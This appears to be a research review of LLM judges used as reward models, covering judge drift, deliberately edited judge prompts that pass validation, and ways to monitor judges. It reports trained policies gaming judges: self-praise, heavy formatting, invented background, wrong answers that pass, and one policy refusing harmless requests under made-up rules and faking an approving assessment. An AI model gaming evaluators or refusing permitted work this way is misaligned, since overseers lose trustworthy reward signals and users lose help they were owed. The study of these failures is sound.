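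| Summaries: coverage | −0.193 | 0.83 | 31.9% |
| Summaries: coherence | −0.134 | 0.78 | 51.0% |

On helpfulness, the judge gave lower scores but ranked the answers in much the same order. A uniform drop like this would hardly affect training with GRPO, but it would push many answers below a fixed pass mark. On verbosity, the average score barely moved, but the low correlation means the new scores often differed from the earlier ones on which answers were wordy. Some of that difference may be random variation between runs.

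A developer reading the new prompt could have guessed that scores would drop, but not that helpfulness would drop most and verbosity would rise slightly. The line about flawless work is also a score anchor, which some developers would count as part of the rubric.

### A changed standard can pass validation

Developers usually check a revised judge against a benchmark of labelled examples. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, found that this check can miss large changes on other data. Their judge, Qwen3-14B, read two responses and chose the better one, and its accuracy was the share of choices that matched human preferences. They deliberately edited the judge's text so that accuracy held up on a benchmark but dropped on a different set of conversations, called the target.

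| Target | Benchmark accuracy, before and after | Target accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real-world requests | 0.728, 0.732 | 0.619, 0.524 |
| Helpfulness, creative writing | 0.728, 0.721 | 0.591, 0.545 |
| Harmlessness, RMB dataset | 0.686, 0.706 | 0.826, 0.547 |
| Harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF dataset | 0.674, 0.691 | 0.698, 0.627 |

Target accuracy fell by as much as 9.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 27.9 for harmlessness. In those two cases, the edited judge did little better than guessing, which would give an accuracy of 0.5. The same edited texts also lowered target accuracy when two other models, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek-V3, served as judges.

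These figures come from deliberate attempts to do harm. When Ding and colleagues tuned the text only for benchmark accuracy, target accuracy dropped by 1.5 and 0.9 points on the two helpfulness sets and by 4.7 points on PKU-SafeRLHF, and rose by 2.4 points on RMB. A developer acting in good faith should therefore expect smaller losses, but the benchmark wouldn't reveal those either.

In one example, many people would accept either the original standard or the changed one. A user asked how a startup founder at a party might describe their work promoting businesses online. Under the original text, the judge had to consider depth and level of detail, among other qualities, and it preferred a response with several possible phrasings, which matched the human label. The judge switched to a response with a single phrasing when the edited text required it to penalise context that the user hadn't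 requested.

The bias carried over into trained policies. Ding and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on preferences from the original judge and another on preferences from the edited judge, then used DeepSeek-V3 to compare their answers. On target conversations, the copy trained with the edited judge won 40.2% of the helpfulness comparisons and 41.7% of the harmlessness comparisons, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

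The same thing happened on the benchmark conversations, where the edited judge was as accurate as the original. Copies trained and tested there won only 43.1% and 33.7%. Two judges can make the same number of mistakes on different examples, and a policy can learn from mistakes that follow a pattern. A developer therefore can't assume that a revision left the training signal unchanged just because kappa stayed the same.

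Ding and colleagues also tried three common remedies: adding correctly labelled examples to the judge's prompt, taking a majority vote of three judge models, and requiring edits to pass a second benchmark. These reduced the 9.5-point loss to 9.0, 5.8 and 4.3 points respectively. The first two reduced the 27.9-point loss only to 25.3 and 25.7 points, and the third left it unchanged. Voting can't remove an error caused by text that all three models read.

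Ding and colleagues edited the judge's whole prompt, including the criteria, so it is an inference that their results would hold if only the scoring instructions changed. The inference is plausible because a rule against unrequested context could appear in either the rubric or the scoring instructions, and Li found that a new scoring prompt can shift some ratings much more than others. But fixed criteria and weights would rule out some of Ding and colleagues' edits, so the losses might be smaller.

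### Is a stricter judge a better one to optimise against?

A study of legal questions suggests that strictness alone is a poor goal for judge instructions, even if loose ones invite gaming. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two LLM judges score answers to Swiss law school exam questions from 0 to 100. Qwen3-32B was more lenient than DeepSeek-V3. Both had the same judge prompt, so the difference came from the models.

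The researchers optimised the prompts of four answering models. In each of six rounds, a judge scored the answers to 60 questions. The answering model then criticised answers that had scored below their original level and edited its own prompt. The researchers used another 240 questions to choose which prompt to keep. They repeated the process with each judge and tested the final prompts on 2,541 new questions. The table shows the strict judge's scores on those new questions.

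| Answering model | Original prompt | Prompt optimised with strict judge | Prompt optimised with lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.3 | 49.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 58.6 | 59.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.9 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6 | 62.6 | 68.7 |

For three of the four models, the strict judge gave higher scores to the prompt optimised with the lenient judge than to the one optimised with its own feedback. Prompts optimised with the strict judge raised the lenient judge's scores by 1.0 to 5.8 points, compared with 4.2 to 6.7 for prompts optimised with the lenient judge.

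Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the feedback. The strict judge mostly objected to things answers shouldn't have included, which led to prompts full of prohibitions and rules for particular cases. One listed the articles of the criminal code to avoid in a defamation case. The lenient judge mostly pointed out omissions, which led to general plans for legal analysis that also worked on other questions.

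The two judges differ in more than severity, and each combination had only one optimisation run, so the study can't show that leniency caused the better results. Higher scores also may not mean better legal answers. The researchers reviewed ten questions with especially large gains and found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible, but every improved answer was also longer. Because they chose these questions for their large gains, the review provides little evidence about the others.

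The lenient legal judge still distinguished between answers, so this result doesn't conflict with the earlier example, in which a lenient judge passed 90% of bad outputs and left the policy little reason to improve. The legal judge gave the four models average scores between 52 and 64 before optimisation, which left plenty of room for improvement. A developer who tightens the scoring instructions should check that the judge has become better at telling good answers from bad ones, because lower scores alone don't show this.

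### Separating a change in the judge from a change in the policy

Suppose the average score of the ibuprofen policy rises from 0.60 in May to 0.75 in June, and the developer has revised both the policy and the scoring instructions in between. If the developer has saved the policy's outputs to the same questions from both months, the judge can grade both sets under both versions of the instructions, with the judge model and rubric unchanged:

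| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| May outputs | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| June outputs | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The May outputs haven't changed, so their rise from 0.60 to 0.70 comes from the judge. Under the new instructions, the June outputs score 0.05 more than the May outputs, and that difference comes from the policy:

0.75 − 0.60 = (0.70 − 0.60) + (0.75 − 0.70) = 0.10 + 0.05

Two-thirds of the apparent progress came from the change in the standard. This calculation needs only the stored May scores and the new judge, so it still works if the old judge is no longer available. The remaining score, 0.64, is a useful check because it shows the policy also improved under the old instructions. If it had been 0.55, the policy would have appeared to improve under the new instructions but not under the old ones.

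Regrading saved outputs shows that the judge has changed, but the developer needs human labels to tell which version is right. If human graders gave the May outputs an average of 0.61 under the same rubric, the scores under the new instructions would be too high.

Li monitors the judge with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-scored outputs that the current judge grades repeatedly. A change in the policy can't affect these outputs, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores moves, the judge must have changed. After a planned revision, a developer can regrade the whole anchor set at once and compare the results for each criterion before adopting the new instructions.

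Continuous monitoring is necessary when the judge might change without notice, for example because a provider updates the model. In Li's main setup, the judge regrades one of 200 anchors, chosen at random, for every five new outputs. The program that monitors the judge treats each regrading as a bet that the judge has become harsher. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it each time by

1 + λ(g₀ − g)

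where g is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, g₀ is the average of that gap before monitoring began, and λ is the size of the bet. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If the judge becomes harsher and every gap is 0.05 below the baseline, a bet of λ = 1 multiplies the stake by 1.05 each time, and it passes 100 after 95 regradings. Real gaps vary, so the stake grows less smoothly.

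For chatbot answers, Li runs ten such series, one in each direction for each of the five ratings, and raises an alarm if any stake reaches 100. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. In simulations where nothing changed, Li's method raised a false alarm in 3% of runs, compared with 75% for the common alternative of repeating an ordinary significance test after each new score.

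When the stricter prompt replaced the original, Li's method correctly identified a change in the judge in 110 of 120 runs with chatbot answers and in all 120 with summaries. In half of these runs, the system had also become worse. In such cases, the method reports only the change in the judge, because the judge's scores are no longer reliable evidence about the system. The developer then has to test the system again.

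Identifying small changes correctly requires many anchors. In one test, a model update raised the average ratings of chatbot answers by at most 0.072. All 60 runs reached the right verdict with 200 anchors and a regrading every five outputs, but only 4 did with 50 anchors and a regrading every 20 outputs.

The anchors can also miss changes. Li's method pools all topics, so a judge that becomes lenient only on medical questions may not trigger an alarm. Human labels also become outdated if people's standards change. The anchors should include every kind of output that the judge grades, and Ding and colleagues' results are a further reason for this. They should also be separate from the calibration set, because an optimiser may have overfitted the instructions to those examples.

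Monitoring for change doesn't reveal errors that were there from the start. A judge that has always rewarded self-praise will keep the same gap from the human scores and never trigger Li's alarm. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluator drift, in which the criteria for judging updates change, from distortion by a fixed but biased evaluator. They also recommend tracking changes to an evaluator as part of the system's configuration. For an LLM judge, this would mean storing each score with the versions of the model, rubric and scoring instructions that produced it.

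### Can people audit the instructions by reading them?

Scoring instructions are ordinary text, so a person can read every edit, which is impossible with changes to a model's weights. The best evidence that this helps comes from Biddulph and Carroll, who ran GEPA on tasks with deliberately flawed reward functions and found that the optimised prompts usually included a plain English description of the reward-hacking strategy. In one task, the reward was higher for agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users and correcting those of sceptical users. The optimised prompt included an instruction to check how the user had treated earlier advice and then either confirm or debunk the belief. Deleting such passages reduced the hacking and improved true performance, although in a few cases the remaining text still encouraged hacking.

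These were prompts for policies, and a judge's prompt is harder to audit this way. A policy prompt that describes how to deceive trusting users is obviously wrong, but "When torn, choose the lower score" is a sensible instruction for a judge. Any problem lies in how many verdicts it changes and which ones. Wahi, comparing optimisation through weights, selection and prompts, describes the same limitation for prompts in general. People can inspect the text, but a small edit may have large effects that they can't predict from it.

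In a test close to an audit, Ding and colleagues showed human and LLM readers the original and edited judge texts without saying which was which, and asked which was better designed. Both groups tended to prefer the edited text, even though it made the judge less accurate on the target conversations. The readers weren't looking for a hidden change in the standard, and readers warned about one might do better. But a reviewer who approves edits because they seem clearer and more thorough could easily approve these.

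An audit can also miss leniency that the judge model already has. In an early version of one of Biddulph and Carroll's tasks, the model already tended to leave out criticism of its own work, so the optimised prompt didn't need an instruction to do this. Likewise, the judge in *OPD Before RL* rewarded self-praise without being instructed to.

*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) found that unintelligible text can often replace a natural-language prompt and produce similar behaviour. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely unintelligible prompt from GEPA, which uses a language model to write its edits, so unintelligible prompts are a greater concern with optimisers that don't have to write normal sentences.

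Reading the edited instructions works better when combined with regrading saved outputs. For each edited sentence, the developer can run the judge on those outputs with and without it and collect the verdicts that change. A doctor may see nothing wrong with an instruction to accept "any reasonable mention of a risk", but will object on seeing that it leads the judge to give 5 points to "It carries some serious risks."

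## How can a trained model still exploit a judge whose rubric is fixed?

Even when the rubric's text is fixed, a policy can find outputs on which the judge misapplies the rubric, or bad outputs that earn full marks when the judge applies it correctly. The ibuprofen judge might credit a warning that the answer never gives, or it might raise the score because the answer has neat headings or claims to be complete. A better judge could avoid these mistakes, but it would still have to give full marks to an answer that meets all three criteria and recommends a dangerous dose.

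### Credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how undeserved credit builds up during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. For each subject, a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave the reward in one run and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave it in another, with otherwise identical settings.

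Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions. The panel used the same rubrics and scoring instructions as the training judges, so any difference in verdicts came from the judge models themselves. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

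A rising score can reflect real learning as well as exploitation. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous checkpoint:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge credited an early ibuprofen answer only for brevity, and 25 steps later it credits a new answer for brevity, naming the risk (5 points) and saying when to see a doctor (3 points). If all three panel members find no real warning about the risk, the exploitation rate is 5/8, or 62.5%, of the newly credited points. A credit counts as exploitation only if all three members reject it, so the rate probably understates the problem. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as both training judges and may share some of their mistakes.

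| Training judge | Subject | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, the panel rejected most of the new credit that the weak judge gave the policy. HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, showed the same decline. The medical policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277. The one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. GPT-4.1 graded these answers, so the result doesn't depend on the panel, though it still depends on an LLM judge.

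Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but under the weak judge their exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Mahmoud and colleagues then had language models describe and sort all 53,447 undeserved credits. The examples in the table apply their categories to ibuprofen.

| What the judge did | Share of cases | Example |
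|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the risk and who is most at risk, and the answer gives only the risk |
| Treated something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer says to "take care", and the judge infers a warning about bleeding |
| Accepted something related or merely on topic | 29.4% | The answer discusses side effects in general, and the judge credits it for naming the main one |

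The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy therefore seems to have learned to write more of the answers that LLM judges in general tend to misread, rather than finding a trick that works only on GPT-4o-mini.

The most common of these mistakes, accounting for 32.9% of the undeserved credits, was overlooking that the answer didn't meet part of a criterion. The scoring instructions already required every judge to withhold credit unless the answer met all parts, with an exception for lists of examples. A developer who optimises the instructions may therefore find the right rule and still have a judge that doesn't follow it reliably.

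### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of trouble that needs no judge at all, and found one by comparing the policy with itself:

1. The policy receives a question together with its rubric and writes ten answers.
2. A program calculates the average log-probability that the policy assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) of these answers. A log-probability is 0 for a certain token and more negative for less likely ones.
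3. The program repeats the calculation for the same answers after removing the rubric from the prompt.
4. It subtracts the first average from the second.

The result is the self-internalization gap. If the averages are −1.0 with the rubric and −1.4 without it, the gap is −0.4. If the average without the rubric later rises to −1.1, the gap shrinks to −0.1, which means the policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it writes when it can see it. Learning to fool the judge does not in itself move a policy in that direction.

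In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judges, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score was highest at or near the final checkpoint, so it gave no sign that training should stop earlier.

The comparison works because the policy could already write good answers when it saw the rubric. The panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt, while the weak-judge run never scored above 0.38 without it. Mahmoud and colleagues also checked that the answers written with the rubric stayed good throughout training, since the gap could have closed if those answers had got worse. Length doesn't explain the result, because answers lengthened most under the weak judges, where the gap stopped closing.

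### Style and claims of success

A judge can also respond to features that are not in its rubric. Real judges have many such biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang and colleagues therefore added one known bias at a time. One judge scored each answer under the rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 to the reward if the answer contained a single chosen feature. The feature was particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a set output format. For each feature, they trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, once on general instruction-following tasks and once on medical conversations, for a total of eight runs.

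Hacking developed in six of them. The researchers dated its onset to the first step where the bonus clearly separated the two scores and the rewarded feature was common among high-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds for "clearly" and "common" and took the most frequent result. The last column gives each policy's score on a benchmark for the skill it was supposed to learn.

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Early odds ratio | Benchmark score |
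|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Set format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Medical | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If one in five successful answers praised itself (odds of 1 to 4) and one in three unsuccessful answers did (odds of 1 to 2), the ratio would be 0.5. On both sets of tasks, hacking began earlier for features with higher ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature found in good answers spreads while the policy is still learning the task, which gives it more chances to earn the bonus. The order stayed the same when they changed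 the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

Self-praise was the slowest hack to appear and the most damaging. The untrained model scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on the medical one, and training without any added bias raised these to 33.3 and 47.4. Both self-praising policies finished well below the untrained model. The other two medical policies finished slightly above it, but improved less than the model trained without added bias. *Correlated Proxies* wouldn't count these two as reward hacking, because its definition requires performance to fall below the starting point.

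The researchers suspect that in the two runs without hacking, the policy rarely or never produced the rewarded feature, so it couldn't learn to exploit the bonus. A run that shows no hacking after a few hundred steps is therefore weak evidence that the judge has no exploitable bias.

An artificial bonus is simpler than a real bias because it is the same size whenever the feature appears. But policies also learn to exploit biases that nobody planted, as the self-praising science model in *OPD Before RL* did.

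Wang and colleagues knew when each hack began, so they could test ways of detecting it. They built an agent that reads the training log, including prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but doesn't see how much of each score is bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, suggests a possible shortcut, counts how often it occurs and narrows down when it started to spread. The best version found the hack in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting point was off by 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found all six but was off by 33 to 70 steps, depending on the model behind it. Two simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed three runs. One self-satisfied answer looks normal, and the problem becomes obvious only when there are many. All six runs contained a hack, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

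### Wrong answers that passed against an answer key

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes a hack that arose by accident in one of 16 training runs. The policy, again Qwen3-4B, trained on factual questions, and GPT-4o judged its answers. The task was easier than most judging tasks because the judge's prompt contained the correct answer, and the judge only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. After about 400 steps, judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

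Su then examined answers to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions from the end of training. The judge passed 47 of them (31.3%), but a text search found the reference answer or its main words in only 10 of the 150 (6.7%). Of the 47 answers that the judge passed, 40 contained neither. (The post's opening summary gives 6.7% as the share of "correct" answers containing the reference, but its table shows that this is the share of all answers.) Su doesn't explain why judged accuracy was so much lower in this sample than on the training curve, though both figures were far higher than the text search could support.

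The trained model had learned to present its answers with headings, bold type, bullet points and sections of invented background. To test whether this style mattered, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat the untrained model's answers without changing their content, and the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The test assumes that the reformatting added no correct information. Reformatting the trained model's answers raised its SimpleQA accuracy by 10 points but lowered its accuracy on the kind of question used in training by 4 points.

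The judge's mistakes were also consistent. When Su ran it five times on the same answers, it gave 95% to 97% of them the same verdict every time. Averaging repeated verdicts reduces noise, but it would have done almost nothing about this bias.

Su's group then replaced the judge's long prompt, which was full of worked examples and special cases, with five lines asking whether the two answers meant the same thing. They haven't seen the hack since. If the new prompt were the reason, that would be encouraging for the fixed-rubric design, because the scoring instructions changed while the standard stayed the same. But the hack had appeared in only one of 16 runs before the change. At that rate, another 16 runs would have a 36% chance of showing no hack, and Su doesn't report how many runs used the new prompt.

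### Full marks for a worse answer

Even without any misreading, optimising for a rubric can make answers worse. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the model it had started from. When the panel's models judged pairs of answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. When the same models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

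| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes and give little weight to avoiding faults. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria for the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Only 8.6% went to criteria for avoiding faults, such as false statements. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

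The simplest way to include more is to write more, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers also contained more false claims. For a given question, answers that met more of the presence criteria had more errors but not a higher error rate, so the policy was mostly making more claims, each about as likely to be wrong as before. The ibuprofen rubric encourages the same behaviour, because eight of its ten points are for including something and an answer that triples in length can lose at most the two points for brevity.

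HealthBench's own rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults. On its questions, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 instead of 1.02. That fits the explanation, though the questions differ as well as the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues call all of this evidence correlational because they didn't retrain the policy with rebalanced rubrics.

The judges without a rubric still had a standard. Their instructions named five qualities, told them to count false claims, and said that a long list with several errors should score lower than a short, accurate answer. These instructions almost describe the trained policy's faults. The comparison therefore shows that the rubrics leave out things that another reasonable standard includes, but people might weigh completeness against length differently. The comparison used no human raters and only one training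 run per setting.

A stronger training judge limited the damage. In ratings by GPT-5.4 alone, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. But even the strong-judge science policy, which did best, won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting point.

The self-internalization gap did not reveal the exploitation in these runs. Under both strong judges, it kept narrowing until the end of training, because it measures how closely the policy's answers resemble those it writes when shown the rubric. If the rubric has no criterion for the dose of ibuprofen, both sets of answers can get the dose wrong. Scoring instructions can't correct this omission without adding a criterion, which would change the fixed standard.

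### Do better judges solve the problem?

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a stronger model as the judge made exploitation much less common in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. It isn't obvious what makes a judge strong enough. Only the judge's own accuracy may matter, or the judge may have to be more capable than the policy, in which case every improvement in policies would require a better judge.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) tried to tell these apart using school mathematics problems. Wang trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against various judges in 12 pairings. Each judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer or any rubric, and classified the final answer as right or wrong. The table shows the smaller policy's results with three of the judges after 150 steps.

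| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

None of the 12 pairings raised average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. When Haosen Wang rewarded the policies for answers that were actually correct, the larger one improved by 5.4 points. The smaller one still showed no clear improvement, so the judges don't fully explain its lack of progress. The incorrect solutions that the judges accepted looked ordinary. In one accepted by the 7-billion-parameter judge, every step was right until the end, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

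The study measured how deeply each judge was fooled by dividing the rise in its acceptance rate for wrong answers by the largest possible rise. A judge that goes from accepting 20% of wrong answers to accepting 60% has a value of 0.5, because its rate rose 40 points out of a possible 80. Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training were fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairings (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the capability gap between judge and policy was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero.

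Comparing two of the pairings tests the rival explanations more directly, and suggests that the gap in ability between policy and judge was not decisive. The gap was wider between the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter judge than between the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge. A decisive gap should have made the 3-billion-parameter judge take at least as long to reach a value of 0.5, but it took about 26 steps, while the 7-billion-parameter judge took about 90.

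Haosen Wang still concludes that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it could solve the problems about as well as the policy could. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the policy, the case that matters most to a developer training a model more capable than any available judge. Kenton and colleagues, whom Haosen Wang cites, report that hacking gets worse in that case. Choosing a judge by size does not solve the problem, because the values for judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 depending on the model family.

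### Judges that reason before scoring

Another way to strengthen a judge is to let it think at length before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on open-ended requests, such as writing tasks, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Mahmoud and colleagues used as a strong training judge. It scored a large set of answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller models to reproduce its scores. Some of these training judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained policies against each judge and had the gold judge check the results.

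Every judge that scored without reasoning first led to severe hacking: the policy reached top scores from the training judge while its score from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. When judges reasoned before scoring, the policies' gold scores kept rising, provided the judges had been trained to copy the gold judge's written reasoning. The table shows these outcomes alongside each judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

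| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, immediate score | 0.878 | Rises, then falls |
| The same, with a rubric for each request | 0.897 | Rises, then falls |
| 8 billion, reasons first, hasn't copied the gold judge's reasoning | 0.860 | Rises, then falls |
| 4 billion, reasons first, has copied it | 0.859 | Keeps rising |
| 8 billion, reasons first, has copied it | 0.893 | Keeps rising |

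Agreement on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of how a judge would perform under optimisation. The judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed, and the judge with the lowest was one of the two that seemed to succeed. Adding rubrics, which the gold judge had written for each request, improved agreement but didn't stop the hacking.

The reasoning judges only appeared to succeed. When Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of the high-scoring policies, they found that the policy consistently refused harmless requests, such as one for an essay on self-improvement. It justified each refusal with a rule it had made up, then added text presented as an independent assessment approving the refusal. Both the training judge and the gold judge gave these useless answers high marks.

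This policy also fooled GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment, which compares answers on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. On the creative-writing part, the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time, which put a model with 8 billion parameters ahead of several of the leading models of 2025. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts. A second policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on those prompts by a similar kind of deception.

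Liu and colleagues had seen early signs of such tricks and had already written rules against them into the gold judge's instructions. After discovering the full strategy, they changed the instructions' format, content and structure and added rules against that particular deception, but the strategy still fooled the gold judge. They wrote these instructions by hand and tried them with only one judge model, so a systematic search for better instructions, or a newer model, might do better.

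The training judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, so they may also have learned its blind spots. Because both scores rose together, only reading the answers revealed the problem.

### Weights, samples and prompts

In the training experiments above, the optimiser changed the policy's weights. A system can exploit the same judge by selecting among samples or by rewriting its prompt, as an optimised prompt did when it filled explanations with a contract judge's favourite technical terms. Wahi compares the three methods using a made-up policy with only five possible outputs and two faulty judges:

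| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Score from judge A | Score from judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Judge A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Judge B overrates the most common one, a. Before optimisation, average true quality is 0.31.

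With judge A and best-of-n sampling, choosing the best of 8 raises true quality to 0.68, because the batch often contains the good output c and seldom contains e. Choosing the best of 100 lowers it to 0.29, slightly worse than not optimising at all. With thousands of samples it approaches 0.10, because the batch almost always contains e and the judge picks it. Wahi's stand-in for weight training, which can shift probability freely between outputs, raises true quality to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40. The stand-in for prompt optimisation can shift probability only in a limited way, so it can't concentrate entirely on e, and true quality ends at 0.60.

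Prompts no longer look safer with judge B, because the output it overrates is already common and even a limited shift is enough to exploit it. The prompt stand-in lowers true quality to 0.04 while raising the score to 0.87. Selection and weight training also lower quality with this judge. How much a method can exploit a judge therefore depends on both where the judge's errors are and how far the method can move the policy. Real prompts don't follow Wahi's formula, so these figures illustrate the argument but don't estimate actual risks.

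The methods also differ in whether their effects last. Selection changes nothing permanently, but it can return a bad output whenever the batch contains one that the judge overrates. A bad instruction in a shared prompt or a bad habit stored in the weights can affect every later answer, but only the instruction can be inspected.

Judge A's error shows why calibration is a weak defence against rare exploits. Output e makes up one in 200 of the policy's ordinary outputs. A calibration set of 100 such outputs would have a 61% chance of missing it, and if it appeared once, the mistake would barely affect Cohen's kappa. Yet best-of-100 sampling would return e 39% of the time.

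## When should the rubric itself be revised, and by whom?

The best argument against fixing a rubric before training is that doing so works only if the people writing it can foresee the ways an answer might be bad. The ibuprofen rubric's writers missed one, since none of its three criteria mentions the dose. Mahmoud and colleagues found similar gaps in real medical rubrics. Training is likely to expose such gaps, because the policy produces outputs that nobody had in mind when writing the criteria.

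### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners write criteria for a language model's outputs. For most of them, the model had to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. Their tool suggested criteria, asked them to mark sample outputs as good or bad, and chose the automatic check for each criterion that best matched their marks.

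At least five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. They wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began by failing any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later decided it was enough if most of the entities were. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. It is a change in what people want, whereas judge drift is a change in how a judge behaves.

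Looking at outputs before writing the criteria helps. Two practitioners graded outputs first, and one discovered rules that the prompt had left out. But people who graded first still refined their criteria afterwards. Shankar and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't have changed this, because the criteria depended on the particular outputs people saw. That is plausible, but nobody used the tool for more than 40 minutes, so the study can't show it.

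Adding a criterion for an unforeseen mistake closes a gap in the rubric. Relaxing "all" to "most" after seeing how often the model fails is riskier, because people would then be causing the drift towards an easier standard that fixed rubrics are meant to prevent. The original requirement may have been too strict, but a developer would need a reason to relax it other than the model's failure rate. The study didn't measure whether the later criteria were better.

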